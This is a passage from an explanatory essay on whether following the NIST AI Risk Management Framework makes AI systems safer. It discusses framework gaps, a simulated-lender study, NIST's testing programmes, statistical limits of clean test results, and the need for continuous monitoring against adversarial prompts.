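Defenders can answer that these faults come from using only part of the framework, and that a firm that skips the testing subcategories has not really followed it.

This deals with selection, but the subcategories themselves allow the other gaps. A firm that applied all 72 would still set its own risk tolerance under MAP 1.5. It could also leave risks unmeasured under MEASURE 1.1 and use its own staff as assessors under MEASURE 1.3. Firm A could complete the entire Core in good faith and keep its chatbot running.

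Defenders can also point out that NIST never offered the framework as proof of safety. The Workday case study carries a notice that NIST "does not validate or endorse any individual organization" or its approach to using the framework.

If NIST doesn't treat use of the framework as proof that a product is safe, a vendor cannot cite NIST as support for that claim. On its *Responsible AI Practices* page, Workday puts the Coalfire evaluation under the heading "AI built responsibly. Solutions you can trust." The evaluation supports the first sentence much better than the second, because Coalfire looked at processes rather than the product a customer has to trust.

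Companies can still make the weaker argument that firms that follow the framework tend to deploy fewer harmful systems. None of the four gaps refutes this. The claim is about what happens across many firms, so the framework's wording can't settle it.

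## What studies and system tests have found

In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short section of version 1.0, NIST said its future work would include "ways to measure bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems". This requires evidence about outcomes, such as whether firms that follow the framework deploy fewer harmful systems. NIST intended to develop the metrics and methods with others and share the results broadly. In the meantime, it encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had made them better at managing AI risks.

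NIST does not seem to have published its own study of the framework's effectiveness. In June 2026, more than three years after NIST released the framework, its overview page linked to the Playbook, a roadmap, a crosswalk and examples of use, but not to any such study.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing the harm done by AI systems at firms that follow the framework and firms that don't would not be enough to show whether the framework makes systems safer. Careful firms are probably more likely to adopt it, so their systems might be safer even if the framework did nothing.

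Incident records are also a poor guide, because a firm that follows the framework should get better at finding its own failures. Suppose two vendors' chatbots each give 100 harmful answers a month. The vendor that follows the framework monitors its chatbot and makes it easy to complain, so it finds 80 of them, while the other vendor finds 20. The first vendor's chatbot then looks four times as dangerous in the records. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking both chatbots the same questions, ideally before and after a vendor adopts the framework.

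Specialists who design checks on AI systems mostly assume that good processes lead to good outcomes. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which outside assessors examine both how an organisation builds a system and what the system does. The assessors interview the people involved, from the organisation's leaders to affected communities, and score the system against a table of best practices. Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that it finds problems specific to a system.

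Kim and colleagues did not try to show that better processes cause better outcomes. They call it a "widely accepted premise" that design and governance shape how a system behaves, and they say that rigorous validation would take long-term studies across different domains. The defenders' argument for the AI RMF depends on this premise, which is reasonable, but its wide acceptance does not replace measuring the effect. The AI RMF isn't unusual in lacking such evidence, since they say that most existing approaches to evaluating AI lack empirical evidence that they are usable or effective.

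### A simulated lender

The nearest thing to a direct test of the framework is a simulation. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, gave the AI RMF to a language model, GPT-5.5, and had it play employees of a consumer lender. They varied three things:

- The employee's role: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, or the "system owner" who looks after the AI system.
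- The system: a conventional machine-learning model that scores the risk of a loan, or a "copilot" built on a large language model that helps underwriters (the staff who decide on loans).
- The problem: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, or staff who had drifted from the intended workflow and relied too much on the system.

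This gives 24 combinations. The model answered each one five times, for 120 responses. In every prompt, the simulated employee was asked to address the problem, choose measures from the framework, say who had the authority to act, connect the response to risk, and identify its limits. A language model then scored each response separately, with instructions not to reward length, polish or fluent use of the framework's vocabulary.

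The scoring distinguished three levels of success. Local activity was work the employee could do in that role, such as setting up a review or a dashboard. Governance value required that the work help the organisation notice a problem, decide what to do or correct it. Risk reduction also required the response to contain a concrete mechanism that would plausibly make harm less likely or less severe. For example, a system owner's dashboard of refused loans would be local activity. It would have governance value if it reached an executive who could pause the system, and it would count as risk reduction if the executive's decision then changed how underwriters treated applicants.

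| Responses that reached each level | Scoring model | Copilot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local activity | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 120 of 120 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 57 of 120 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 22 of 120 |

It was easy to turn the framework into local activity, but fewer than one in five responses reached plausible risk reduction. This fits the critics' worry that a firm can do a lot of risk-management work without making anyone safer.

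Top executives reached governance value in 30 of 30 responses, line executives in 18, middle managers in 6 and system owners in 3. Simons and Broniatowski point out that executives can stop a system or pay for a fix, while the people closest to the system often see a problem first but can do little about it. They do not think the simulated executives reasoned better. If this difference in authority holds in real firms, a bank reading a vendor's file should check whether the person who signed the risk report could have delayed the launch.

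The type of system had little effect on governance value but a large effect on risk reduction. The scoring model had familiar points of control, such as scores, thresholds and fair-lending tests, and the framework fitted it fully in all 60 responses. It fitted the copilot fully in only 33. A copilot can influence which facts an underwriter notices and how the underwriter justifies a decision, so checking the accuracy of its output is not enough. When the problem was drift and overreliance on the copilot, none of the 20 responses reached risk reduction, even though the framework fitted the system fully in 16 of them. The simulated staff could describe the problem but did not offer a convincing way to correct it.

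The apparent disparity in lending led to governance value most often, in 28 of 40 responses, compared with 16 for the borderline refusal and 13 for drift and overreliance. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that a disparity gets attention at every level of a lender because it triggers familiar legal and compliance procedures. Some of the success in these responses may therefore reflect lending law as much as the framework.

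### What the simulation can support

Simons and Broniatowski measured "risk reduction" by having a language model judge whether a piece of text describes a plausible way to reduce risk. They did not observe a real organisation or any real harm. They acknowledge that they simulated staff, studied only consumer lending, and used a scoring method that nobody has validated. They want to repeat the work with people and with several raters.

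The study also gave every simulated employee the AI RMF, with no comparison group that received a different framework or none, so it cannot show whether the AI RMF helps. Without it, the 22 responses that reached risk reduction might still have done so, and the other 98 might have been even worse.

Part of the result also comes from the scoring method. Work counted as governance value only if it connected to somebody with the authority to act. Top executives already have that authority, so their high scores are unsurprising. The gap in risk reduction between the scoring model and the copilot is more informative, because the scoring rules did not favour either system so directly.

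Simons and Broniatowski argue that the simulation, if anything, made the framework look better than it would in a real organization, because the simulated staff knew unusually well who was responsible for what. This is plausible, but the simulated staff also had a disadvantage. Each simulated manager wrote a single response, whereas a real middle manager can call an executive, argue, and come back the next week with better numbers.

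They suggest their results may explain why organisations know about the framework but do not really adopt it. For evidence of that gap, they cite an article by F. H. Kolo (2025) on "RMF adoption in mid-sized enterprises". It is unclear from the title whether "RMF" means the AI RMF or NIST's older Risk Management Framework for information security, so the gap needs better evidence.

### What NIST's testing programmes measure

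A bank that wants to know how a chatbot behaves could rely on tests of the chatbot instead of a claim that it conforms to the framework. NIST started or drafted several testing efforts in 2026, but none of them checks such claims.

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. If "exclusive" means that developers cannot see the data beforehand, they cannot train their models on the answers, which would make the grades more trustworthy. But the grades would apply to models, and the vendor's chatbot also includes the bank's fee schedule, a set of instructions and a procedure for handing customers to a person. Any of these other parts could fail even if the model scored well.

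In November NIST asked for comments on a draft about uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people can do. The call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open until 22 February 2027. An uplift test might give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a difficult laboratory task. Uplift matters most for misuse, such as help with weapons. A low result would be reassuring about that danger, but the bank still would not know whether the chatbot invents fees.

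The vendor would probably find the TEVV-Athlon, NIST's draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations, more useful. ANSI explains that each organisation would design its assessments around its own testing objectives. A vendor could use the results as evidence under MEASURE 2.3 or 2.6, but it could also set easy objectives, much as it can choose a generous risk tolerance. NIST (2026) asked commenters which kinds of testing the draft does not adequately address.

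A vendor could do well in all three without reading the AI RMF, or do badly while following it closely. Researchers could begin the evaluation NIST promised in 2023 by recording which developers follow the framework and comparing their scores with those of similar developers that don't.

### How much a clean test result shows

Suppose the vendor runs 3,000 test conversations and the chatbot gives no seriously harmful answers. The vendor can then say with 95% confidence only that the chatbot gives such answers in no more than about 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no such answers in 3,000 conversations is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001.

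A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 200 harmful answers a month across 200,000 conversations. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests with no harmful answers cannot rule out 200. The upper bound on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of such tests.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Harmful answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 1 in 167 | about 1,200 |
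| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 200 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 20 |
| 600,000 | about 1 in 200,000 | about 1 |

The chatbot at the two invented firms fails once in every 2,000 conversations. Firm A tolerates 1 failure in 1,000, so it needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support its claim that the chatbot is within its tolerance. The chatbot would get through that many without a failure about 22% of the time. Firm B tolerates 1 failure in 10,000, so it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. A tolerance ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests, which gives firms another reason to choose a loose one.

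The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every harmful answer. If they miss half, the upper bound doubles, and finding no harmful answers in 3,000 tests is compatible with 400 harmful answers a month. The vendor and the bank may also disagree on what to count. NIST warns that a developer's risk metrics may not match those of the organisation that deploys the system, and that the developer may not be open about its metrics. For example, a vendor might count only answers that cost a customer money, while the bank also cares about a wrong answer that sends somebody to a closed branch.

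A failure rate is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. NIST says that risk management needs a human baseline where AI is meant to assist or replace people, but that this is difficult because AI systems do tasks differently from people. If the bank's call-centre staff gave 300 seriously harmful answers in the same number of conversations, replacing them with the chatbot could be an improvement, but if they gave only 10, the replacement would be hard to defend.

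### Real customers and attackers

The upper bound holds only if the test conversations resemble the real ones. According to NIST, risks measured in a laboratory or another controlled setting may differ from those that emerge in real use, and some risks stay hidden at first and grow as a system changes. NIST also warns in its Generative AI Profile that current pre-deployment testing may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting in which people will use the system. Its examples include exams written for humans. Passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model can do the professional's job.

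A bigger sample of ordinary conversations doesn't help much against someone trying to make the chatbot fail, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it indefinitely. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails as a system with a finite number of rules, and builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which concern the limits of what such a system can prove. A new rule can block a known attack, but there will always be another prompt that gets past the enlarged set.

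The proof means that a vendor cannot test its chatbot once, fix what it finds and claim the chatbot is secure against all attacks. It doesn't show attackers how to find prompts that break a chatbot, or how often ordinary customers will run into trouble, and a well-defended chatbot can still be very hard to break. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack take more resources than attackers have.

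Continuous monitoring also helps with ordinary failures, because real use supplies far more conversations than any test before launch. Suppose the bank has people read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations every month, and they recognise every harmful answer. If the true failure rate were 1 in 2,000, they would have a 22% chance of finding no harmful answers in the first month and about a 1% chance of finding none in the first three months. Over those three months, the chatbot would have given customers about 300 harmful answers.
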